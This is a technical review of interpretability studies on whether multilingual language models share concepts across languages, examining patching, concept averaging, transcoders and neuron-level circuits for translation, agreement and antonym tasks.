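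Even the Qwen result looks better than it is, because the second autoencoder produces more shared features and the formula therefore divides the disruption by a larger number. At layer 17 of the smaller Qwen model, KL per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, but the number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47, so the total disruption rose from about 0.88 to 1.36. The same calculation gives a higher total at 6 of the 25 Qwen layers that count as improvements.

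With the first autoencoder, around 90 per cent of Gemma's active features were the same across languages, but swapping their values changed the model's most likely next token in 18 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Two languages can use the same features at quite different strengths, just as they can use the same attention head for different signals.

The shared features carry some information about the problem. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than values from a different problem. But Bogdanov and Huang mainly found markers of structure among the most widely shared features, such as punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. The strongest were near the end of the solution, not in the middle of the reasoning. A high shared fraction could therefore partly reflect the common layout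 of a worked answer.

The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers sampled only one solution per problem and language. Swapping features between two different English solutions to the same problem might also cause disruption, so the change of language may not explain all of the disruption. These limitations affect the comparison of the two autoencoders less, because both processed the same solutions. That comparison shows that a similarity score can rise considerably without any change to the model.

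### The case for shared concepts

Steering and subspace transfer avoid most of these problems. Ferrando and Costa-jussà transferred a number direction from English to Spanish, and Boguraev and colleagues transferred such directions among twelve languages and to new verbs, so neither team had to infer shared content from shared heads. These experiments establish the third premise for grammatical number in the languages tested, without relying on the second.

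Grammatical variables such as number also carry meaning. "Plural" usually means more than one, and past tense usually means that something has already happened. Brinkmann and colleagues call such variables "concepts", and in an ordinary sense they are. The gender direction that transfers from "James" and "Mary" to names in other languages may be even closer to a concept of a person. Grammatical variables are good evidence for the limited claim that models have some language-agnostic concepts.

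There is also an argument for expecting concepts to be shared more than grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that a model needs fewer parameters if it represents a property once instead of once per language. Sharing number reduces the parameter count only slightly, because number has few values, but sharing tens of thousands of word meanings and a vast number of facts would reduce it enormously. If training favours a shared representation of "plural", it should therefore favour a shared representation of "cat" even more strongly.

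It is less certain that the model can make that saving. Almost every sentence in its training text contains evidence about number, so it has constant opportunities to align English plurals with Spanish ones. A particular fact may appear only a few times, all in one language. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that sharing causes problems when languages use a category differently, as when a noun and its translation have different genders. Many words have similar mismatches in meaning. Spanish "dedo" covers both "finger" and "toe", so a model that used one representation for "dedo" and "finger" would sometimes get the translation wrong.

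The grammatical evidence can't settle this. A model needs only one direction to encode a variable with two values, so it could encode "plural" along the same direction in every language and still arrange its word meanings differently in each. A circuit for one kind of task also usually doesn't work for another. In Hanna and colleagues' experiment, most pairs of tasks outside a few related groups had almost no transfer, even though all the prompts were in English. The fourth premise may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments on words and facts.

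It's unclear how much of the number direction concerns meaning rather than grammar. English "furniture" refers to several things but takes a singular verb, while Spanish "muebles" takes a plural one. "Furniture" should lie towards the plural end if the direction represents the idea of several things, but near the singular end, with "table", if it represents grammatical number. The agreement experiments used only subjects whose meaning and grammar match, so their results are consistent with either possibility.

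### What the choice of prompts leaves out

Researchers who study facts and reasoning also tend to keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, as Gidi and colleagues did for agreement. If a model has stored a fact in a form it can retrieve only from English prompts, it will answer correctly in English and fail in Japanese. The filter then removes the Japanese prompt, which was the evidence that the fact wasn't shared.

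For grammar, the loss is often small because models get most of the sentences right, but for facts it can be drastic. Fierro and colleagues found that XGLM, a multilingual model, correctly completed 1,812 facts in English, 116 in Korean and 6 in Japanese. They left Korean, Japanese, Hebrew and Persian out of their analysis of that model. Some facts are missing because of word order rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers could use only sentences that end with the answer, and Japanese sentences normally end with the verb. Another model, mT5, can fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence, and it correctly completed 358 Japanese facts.

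The maths experiment has the same limitation. Bogdanov and Huang kept between 60 and 202 of the 250 problems, and they say their results apply only to successful reasoning in all six languages. They excluded problems that Llama could solve in English but not in Russian, though such problems might have revealed more about where sharing breaks down.

Researchers also tend to choose words that are single tokens, which makes patching much simpler because each word occupies one position. Ferrando and Costa-jussà removed words that Gemma's tokenizer splits, and Zhang and colleagues used verbs that are single tokens in both English and Chinese.

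Experiments with single-token words also skip a step that could differ between languages. When a word consists of several tokens, the model first has to combine them. "Potatoes" may be two tokens in English, while French "pommes de terre" is four. Feucht and colleagues found that concept-copying heads attend mostly to the last token of a word, where models tend to gather its meaning. If a model combines tokens well in English but badly in a language with less training text, these experiments won't detect the difference.

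### Tests for shared words and facts

Researchers can extend the logic of the steering experiment to lexical concepts, which are a much larger set of meanings. They could take the internal state for "cat" from an English prompt and insert it into an Italian prompt about a dog. If the model then produces "gatto", it has used the concept in another language. If it produces "cat", the researchers may only have moved an English word. The test should include words that span several tokens and words without an exact match in the other language, such as Spanish "dedo", which means both "finger" and "toe".

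Removing components can provide a second kind of evidence. Researchers could remove the attention heads that matter for English synonyms and test whether the model still finds French antonyms. They would also need to check that it can still copy nonsense and make French verbs agree. If it can't, failure on the antonyms could simply mean that the removal damaged the model's French in general.

A test for shared facts has to change one stored association without changing how the model retrieves facts in general. Suppose researchers edit a model in English so that it gives Lyon as the capital of France. If English and Italian draw on one stored fact, the model should also answer "Lione" in Italian, while its answers about Germany and about the language spoken in France stay the same. Researchers should also include facts that the model knows in only one language. If it knows a fact only in English,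 they can take its internal state for the subject's English name and insert it while the model processes the Italian prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it could already express the fact in Italian but hadn't retrieved it from the Italian name.

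## Translating a word: separating the concept from the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language of the word, or always represents the two together. They moved internal states between prompts for single-word translation, mainly in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta.

### Moving a book into a prompt about a lemon

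Each prompt contains five example translations, such as Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio". A new German word follows, and the prompt stops at the quotation mark where the Italian translation should begin. The researchers used pairs of prompts that had only this layout in common. In their illustration, the source prompt is for translating BOOK from German to Italian, and the target prompt is for translating LEMON from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token, the quotation mark, from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time:

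| Layer of the patch | What the model now predicts | What the patch has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The language and the concept |

The middle row shows that, at this position, the model represents the output language before the concept. At layers 12 to 16, the copied vector already encodes Italian as the output language but does not yet encode the concept of a book. The later layers then take the concept from the French word for "lemon", which the patch did not change.

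These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The middle stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept in layers that are closer together.

Two explanations fit the table. In the first, which Dumas and colleagues call H1, the model represents the concept independently of any language and then expresses it in the output language. In the second, H2, the model has only language-specific versions of the concept, such as a German BOOK and a French BOOK, and converts one into another. With ten languages, the model would need ten ways of expressing a concept under H1, but 90 conversions under H2, one for each ordered pair of languages.

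The researchers then moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the word being translated. They replaced the vector at the last token of the French word with the one from the German word, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When the patch started anywhere in layers 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". This resembles steering Spanish verbs with an English number direction, except that the patch transfers a word's meaning. The result still doesn't decide between the hypotheses, because a model with a German-to-Chinese conversion could produce the same result.

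### Averaging a concept over several languages

To separate H1 from H2, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. In its simplest form, H1 treats a state as a sum of two parts:

z(BOOK in German) = z(BOOK) + z(German)

The average over k languages is then:

average = z(BOOK) + [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)] / k

If languages share a concept of BOOK, averaging across them preserves it and blends only the language parts. If H2 is right, there is no common z(BOOK), so the average would mix several language-specific concepts. That mixture would fit none of the model's conversions, so translation should get worse.

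The researchers averaged the model's state over five source prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than it had with a state from a single language pair. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples brought no such gain, so the improvement depends on mixing languages. The improvement also appeared in the three other models above, as well as in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23 8B. The researchers compare the average to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when the model maps one language's word poorly to the concept.

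The main experiment has a weakness, however, because Chinese is both one of the five source languages and the language of the expected answer. One of the averaged states therefore comes from a prompt that contains a Chinese word for the concept, and the model might partly be copying that word. The German-to-Italian control can't rule this out, because it contains no Chinese.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided the problem by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, on 398 concepts, all nouns. They also checked whole words, whereas Dumas and colleagues checked only the first token, which "organ" and "organizer" may share. The result held under this stricter test. For most language pairs, the model translated the averaged concept at least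 as accurately as the same concept from an ordinary prompt.

Dumas and colleagues also had the model define the averaged concepts. They gave it a list of words with definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and replaced the last word's state with an averaged one. The model then wrote a definition in English, Chinese or French. A separate model scored how close this definition was in meaning to those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

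The definitions scored at least as well as those the model wrote when given the word itself, and averaging over languages helped slightly. Averaged states from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well. The experiment also worked in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B. These results considerably strengthen the case for shared concepts, because a model could translate a word through a narrow lookup but must use its meaning to define it. However, the score measures only general similarity, so losing a nuance would barely change the score.

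### What the average leaves out

H1 and H2 are two ends of a range. A state could also contain a third part, for whatever is peculiar to one concept in one language:

z(BOOK in German) = z(BOOK) + z(German) + d(BOOK, German)

The term d is zero in the pure form of H1, and under H2 it is so large that little common content remains. Averaging shrinks d along with the language parts. The average of five languages' d terms, if they are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, is 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, as long as a single one. The average could therefore work well even if every language had its own version of the concept, provided the versions had enough in common.

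The test is good evidence against strong entanglement, but it can't show that d is zero. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses averaging to filter out features that translations don't share. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how models separate languages, describes multilingual representations as "neither fully independent nor fully entangled".

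Körner and colleagues give examples of what averaging removes. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without averaging, EuroLLM could translate it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it switched to "attorney", because words for lawyers in other languages don't also mean "avocado". Its translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Without averaging, it copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but with the averaged state it correctly produced "tower".

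Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from choosing a different sense or no longer copying a lookalike, rather than from translating better. These examples depend on the ambiguity of particular words, so they aren't evidence against a shared concept of a lawyer or a tower. But they show that the score can rise after averaging even when the translation loses something the original word conveyed.

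Averaging also worked less well for rare words. When EuroLLM translated the rarest concepts from French or Spanish into English, it made more mistakes with averaged states than without them. Native speakers who checked the answers found that the incorrect ones were more often close, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong. The averaged state can apparently capture a concept's approximate meaning without identifying it exactly.

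*Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) offers a way to describe what such a test can miss. It represents a word by its *usage cloud*, the set of states a model produces for the word across many sentences. A translation can match the centres of two clouds and still lose the distinctions within them. In the paper's example, Mandarin speakers use *xīnkǔ le* in several ways depending on their social relationship. A model that always translates it as "good job" roughly matches the centre but loses the differences between those uses.

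Asking for a single translated word also tests little more than the centre. Hsieh and Lian go further and argue that for some expressions, such as honorifics, no mapping can preserve both the centre and the internal structure. Their evidence is mostly indirect. For instance, translation quality varies by language family, but also with how much data a language has.

### Words without an exact translation

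Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 "picturable" words, including "book", "ant" and "cloud". They note that these concepts are very simple, and that they did not test any like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods.

Agreement between languages is probably strongest for nouns that name things people can picture. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compares 101 basic concepts across languages in the translation model NLLB-200. Its measure of similarity between languages averages 0.77 for nouns for people and 0.72 for natural phenomena, but only 0.45 for pronouns and words such as "here".

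In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied words with no one-word equivalent in another language, using Korean and English emotion adjectives and models trained only on those two languages. Nineteen of the Korean adjectives and 27 of the English ones had no such equivalent. The researchers put each adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean counterpart, extracted the model's vector for it, and measured its similarity to the nearest word in the other language.

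They repeated this with 4,000 combinations of model, layer, processing method and random data split. The untranslatable words tended to have more distant neighbours than the others in 94 per cent of the combinations for Korean and 97 per cent for English. A classifier using these similarities found 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged some words that do have translations.

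The models evidently don't map every emotion word onto its nearest foreign equivalent. But all the combinations reuse the same few hundred words, and if the untranslatable words are also less common, their rarity might explain part of the effect. More importantly, a language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers understand. English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, but an English speaker can describe joy at another's misfortune, and a model could represent that meaning without placing it close to any English word.

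Even words with an obvious translation may have different associations across languages. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, asked whether learning a second language changes a model's English concepts. They trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They aligned the models using 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lies closer to "red" or to "white".

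In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random starting values differed from one another. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for shared concepts. The same English concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast, depending on the second language.

If so, a shared concept may be a compromise between the languages a model has learned, rather than a neutral meaning that they all express. The shifts were limited, however. Each concept's 25 nearest neighbours changed only slightly more than they did between English-only models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained just one model for each second language at each setting, and they measured the models' internal states, not their output. They also can't tell whether the shifts come from differences in meaning between languages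 or from competition for the same parameters.

Most other research on culture-specific meaning examines what models write. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), for instance, provides a dataset of sentences with idioms, wordplay and cultural references that no single translation fully captures. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most tests of cultural knowledge look only at behaviour, and instead searches for neurons that respond to a culture independently of its language.

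A natural next step would be the definition experiment, in which a researcher could insert the model's internal state for the German word "Waldeinsamkeit" into a Korean prompt and ask for a definition. If the model described solitude in the woods, it would be using a concept that Korean has no ready word for. If it described only loneliness or only a forest, part of the meaning would have been lost.

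### The order of word order, language and content

Translating a phrase also requires putting the words in the right order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the patching experiment to cases where languages differ in this respect. One prompt asks for "the green car" in French, where the noun comes first, so the next word should be "voiture". The other asks for "the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first, so the next word should be "rode". Patching from the Dutch prompt into the French one changed Llama 3 8B's prediction in three steps:

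1. From layer 14, the model predicted "verte", French for "green". The patch had changed only the word order.
2. From layer 17, it predicted "groene", Dutch for "green". The patch had now changed the language too.
3. From layer 19, it predicted "rode", Dutch for "red". The content had changed as well.

The experiment covers three models (mGPT, Aya Expanse 8B and Llama 3 8B) and three constructions: adjectives and nouns, the position of the object, and the position of modal verbs. For each combination, the researchers compared the layers where patching had its largest effect on word order, language and content. In eight of the nine, the effect on word order peaked first, then language, then content. In the ninth, Llama 3 with the position of the object, the effects on word order and language peaked at the same layer.

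The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker than the eight out of nine cases suggest. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the patch added at most 5 to 10 percentage points to the probability of a word with only the order changed. In mGPT, the largest rise was 2 points for adjectives and nouns, and it rounded to zero for the other two constructions. When an effect is this close to zero, the layer where it peaks means little. Without mGPT, the order of the stages holds in five of six cases. The evidence that content comes last is much stronger, because the effects are larger and the gap is usually several layers.

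Llama 3 and Aya Expanse each have one attention head that strongly affects word order. Inserting the head's average output from another language had more effect when that language used a different word order, but it didn't noticeably push the model towards the other language. The head's outputs were also no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different ones. These heads seem to have the same function in several languages without producing similar vectors. However, comparing whole vectors could miss a small shared direction, like the one for grammatical number in Gemma 2B.

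Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a more complicated order with full sentences. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as from Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as from Kashmiri to English. They then copied the vector at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they used a vector from a successful translation of a different sentence. If that works equally well, the vector must be carrying something other than the sentence's content. In three models, different information became available at different layers:

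| Model | Layers in the model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Gemma, a vector from the matching sentence and one from a different sentence switched the output to English equally well at layer 16. At layer 17, the matching vector improved the translation, while the other made it worse. The difference was clearer on a reading test with four possible answers, where accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With a vector from another question, accuracy at layer 17 was 26 per cent, about the level of guessing.

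The choice between similar languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came well after the content. This seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues' finding that the instruction to answer in Italian arrived before the concept. But the evidence for the late choice comes from few successful patches. Patching switched at most 12 per cent of outputs between Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8 per cent between Ukrainian and Russian. It switched up to 44 per cent where the languages also had different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese.

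The two studies also measure different things. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next token after the patch, whereas Qian and Scherrer had the model generate a whole sentence. During generation, the model can attend to the examples in the prompt, which are still in the original language, and that may undo the patch. Qian and Scherrer also warn that information missing from the last position may be present elsewhere in the prompt.

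Studies commonly find that some information about the output language reaches the last position before the content does, though the exact choice among closely related languages may come later. The order also depends on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in factual recall.

### Is the shared space English?

A model that represents a concept separately from the languages of the prompt might still represent it in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* using Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

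When the prompt asked for French "fleur" in Chinese, the model correctly output 花, but "flower" appeared in the layers before the output. The pattern was similar for other words. In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the Chinese word nor the English one. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it towards the end.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts in its middle layers, in a space closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating into English and then out of it. The logit lens can't easily distinguish these explanations, because it can only show tokens from the model's vocabulary. Even a state that belonged to no language would appear as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English, that word would probably be English.

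Word order provides a better test. If a model first composed an English phrase, the words should appear in English order. *Separating Syntax from Language* reports that when Llama 3 translates "den roten Apfel" ("the red apple") from German into French, its middle layers favour "apple" over "red". This matches the French "pomme rouge", whereas German and English both put the adjective first. The words look English but their order is already French, so the model can't simply be translating an English phrase it has already composed.

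Körner and colleagues' results also count against a purely English concept space. When EuroLLM answered in Chinese or Russian, concepts averaged over other languages, excluding English, worked at least as well as concepts taken from English prompts. If the model stored concepts as English words, the English prompts should have worked clearly better.

Qian and Scherrer describe the early switch in their experiments as an English default, but the patching alone doesn't establish that, because the vectors that caused the switch came from prompts that asked for English. It shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a model goes through English when it produces Swedish. Evidence from ordinary text is mixed. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that in open-ended writing, words with little meaning of their own don't necessarily go through English, and that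 models differ.

The clearest sign that multilingual models don't need English comes from mGPT, whose training text had no dominant language. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but none in mGPT. The English signal therefore probably reflects a model's training data rather than something every multilingual model needs. But mGPT also has only 1.3 billion parameters, while the other two have 8 billion, so only experiments that vary the training mix and keep the model the same can show which difference matters.

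## Finding antonyms in several languages

Dumas and colleagues moved the meaning of a single word from one prompt to another. Naming a word's opposite requires more, because the model has to get from one meaning to a different one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, does this in English, French and Chinese. The English prompt is `The opposite of "small" is "`, and the French and Chinese prompts mean the same thing. The model has to continue each prompt with a word for "large" in the same language.

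### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Like Brinkmann and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead of single neurons. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing a vector: it reads the layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one:

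output of layer n ≈ D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + … + Dₙfₙ + b

Here f₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, D₁ holds the weights that turn them into a contribution to layer n, and b is a constant. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

The researchers replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". The transcoder imitates those layers imperfectly, so on each prompt they add an error term, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then a simple multiplication, so they can draw an *attribution graph*, in which nodes are features and edges show how much one feature contributes to another or to the output. They remove the weak nodes and edges, then group similar features by hand.

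The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), develops the method on an 18-layer model. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, according to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

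The graphs for the three prompts were very similar. Features for "opposite" and for smallness activated features that promote words for "large". Separate features tracked the language of the text, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and led the model to choose the word in that language. The researchers therefore describe the computation as having an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language.

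Of the 27 features in the groups considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs, so some features were active in every language but more influential in some than in others.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Where the features act | What the model then predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" to "synonym" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
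| "Small" to "hot" | Early layers, at the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language to another | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

For the first two changes, the researchers took the new features from English prompts, and these features still worked in French and Chinese, as we would expect if the languages share content. This method is also more precise than copying a whole vector, because the researchers changed the operation without changing the word or the language.

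However, the synonym features had to be much stronger than normal to change the output. The researchers set them to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the output began to change at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits the idea that the features have the same function in each. But since they had to be so strong, the model probably also uses something else to distinguish a request for a synonym from a request for an antonym.

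The graphs also leave out the step that turns "small" into "large". The "opposite" features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" to their approach. The study by Gidi and colleagues has the reverse limitation, since it examined attention heads but not feed-forward layers. The antonym experiment shows that the request for an opposite has the same effect in three languages, but not that the same heads produce that effect.

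These examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

### Shared features in a larger and a smaller model

To see whether sharing extends beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard index of the features active in the two versions. They used the same measure on unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, to account for features that are active on almost any text.

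Sharing was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the swaps. It counts a feature that is active anywhere in a paragraph, whether or not the feature affects the output. Each model also needs its own transcoder, so part of the difference could come from how well each transcoder breaks its model's computation into features. And with only two models, we can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences, such as training data.

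### The same task in Llama's neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They used the model's own neurons, which avoids the errors a transcoder introduces. Circuits made of neurons can be compact. In the base version of this model, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the relevant behaviour on English subject-verb agreement.

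For antonyms, they wrote 54 prompts, asking for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output on each prompt, then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on one of three properties:

- the *language* of the prompt
- the *concept*, meaning the word in question, such as "hot"
- the *attribute*, meaning the scale the word belongs to, such as temperature

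The researchers scored each neuron by the probability that it contributes more on a random prompt with the property than on a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance. They kept neurons that scored at least 0.9, which usually contribute more when the property is present, and those that scored at most 0.1, which usually contribute less.

Hundreds of neurons passed the test for language, and tens passed the tests for concepts and attributes. Part of this gap may exist because each language has only six prompts and each word has nine, so a neuron can more easily pass the language test by chance.

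The threshold is a demanding one for concepts. Suppose a neuron contributes to the answer for "hot" in k of the nine languages and contributes nothing on any other prompt. Counting ties as half, its score is:

score = (9 + k) / 18

A neuron like this scores 0.89 if it works in seven languages and 0.94 if it works in eight, so it has to work in at least eight to pass. Neuron 1694 in layer 16 scored 1.00 for "hot", meaning it contributed more on each of the nine "hot" prompts than on any of the other 45. Neuron 13885 in layer 14 also scored 1.00 for temperature, which covers both "hot" and "cold". These results confirm, in a different model and without a transcoder, that some units respond to a meaning across many languages.

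The three kinds of neuron are also distributed differently across the layers. Language neurons occur throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. Arora and colleagues place the concept neurons in the early and middle layers, and the attribute neurons only in the middle.

Their list of individual neurons is less clear-cut for concepts. More than half of the concept neurons that pass the threshold are in layer 20 or later, and some of these probably represent the answer instead of the question. Neuron 3345 in layer 27 scores 1.00 for "big", but its automatic description mentions phrases for small things. Every "big" prompt has "small" as its answer, so the test can't show which of the two the neuron represents. If it represents the answer, it corresponds to the features in Claude that promote words for "large".

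The replication doesn't confirm the shared operation. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for "opposite" that was active on all 54 prompts, although they found such a neuron for state capitals in another task. Many neurons could represent the operation together, but these prompts are poorly suited to finding them because they all ask for an opposite. Adding prompts that ask for synonyms would provide a contrast.

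Arora and colleagues also do not report trying to change the answers by adjusting the antonym neurons. They estimated each neuron's contribution from a simplified version of the model. A direct test would be to suppress the "hot" neurons and activate the "small" ones on a Hindi prompt, then see whether the model gives the Hindi word for "large".

### Changing the mix of training languages

The studies of Claude and Llama used models that were already trained, so neither could test how the training data affects sharing. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so each had only 2.5 per cent when English had 90. They trained another model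 on equal amounts of the other four languages, without English.

For each mix that included English, the researchers trained a 12-layer model on web text and a 4-layer model on simple stories. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the bias towards English in Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoders. They then gave each feature a multilingual score:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

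Here p is the share of the feature's active text samples that come from each language. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared features don't depend on English. The 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, perhaps because they have too few layers to develop separate stages.

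Sharing also depended on the word the model had to predict. The model relied on shared features in the middle layers to predict content words, such as "seasons", but used mostly language-specific features to predict prepositions, such as "of" after "It was a piece". This complicates any simple claim that grammar is shared first and meaning later. Choosing a preposition differs from marking a noun as plural, since it takes knowledge of a particular language's idioms as well as its grammar.

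Harrasse and colleagues also report that the features specific to one language overlap with those specific to another by 77 to 89 per cent on average, but this result is hard to use. They define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. Almost no feature could meet that definition for two languages, so the figures must be based on something else.

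#### Changing the output language

Harrasse and colleagues found a few late features that were active on at least half of the tokens in a given language. They set one language's late features to zero and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes or a search for the right intervention strength.

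Lindsey and colleagues changed the language through features in the first few layers. The two results are compatible, because Harrasse and colleagues found that the late features take their information from early ones. They also found early features for the output language after an opening quotation mark, as in Claude, but these features did not appear consistently on other kinds of prompt. The clean separation of language from meaning in the antonym prompts may therefore be partly due to their format.

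#### Why the models did worse outside English

On the prompt asking for the opposite of "men", the model often did worse in Arabic than in English, although the middle layers share so much across languages. In the model with 90 per cent English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic when the English share fell to 50 per cent. When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer.

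This intervention is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers strengthened the features for men and women, weakened those that made the model repeat "men", and tried multipliers of up to 30 in each direction. A strong enough intervention might make the model answer "women" on almost any prompt. Applying the same intervention to prompts where "women" is wrong would show whether it corrects the model's reasoning or just forces that answer.

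Harrasse and colleagues attribute the wider gap mainly to the stages before and after the shared one. They trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, but it still split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. By their count, 89 per cent of the Arabic tokens carried no meaning, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. The first layers have to reassemble these tokens, and languages whose words were split more had weaker connections to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82, though from only five languages).

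To find weaknesses in how the model produces output, the researchers trained it further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features began to promote words in the chosen language more strongly. The early layers also became better at assembling words in Arabic and German, but worse in Chinese. So a model can share a concept across languages and still fail to activate it from an Arabic word, or fail to produce the Arabic word for it.

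### Common adjectives and simple opposites

The swaps in Claude are better evidence about word meanings than any result on verb agreement. They also allow a direct comparison with Chinese, which Gidi and colleagues could include only in their looser measure. The results support the idea that Claude uses the same concepts across languages for a few very common adjectives, and the same representation of a request for their opposites.

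However, opposites are the word meanings that most resemble grammatical variables. "Small" and "large" are two ends of one scale, much as singular and plural are two values of number. All six words in the Llama study come from three such scales, and a model could share these scales across languages without sharing the thousands of meanings that have no obvious opposite. Changing "small" to "hot" partly addresses this concern, because it moves the model to another scale instead of the other end of the same one.

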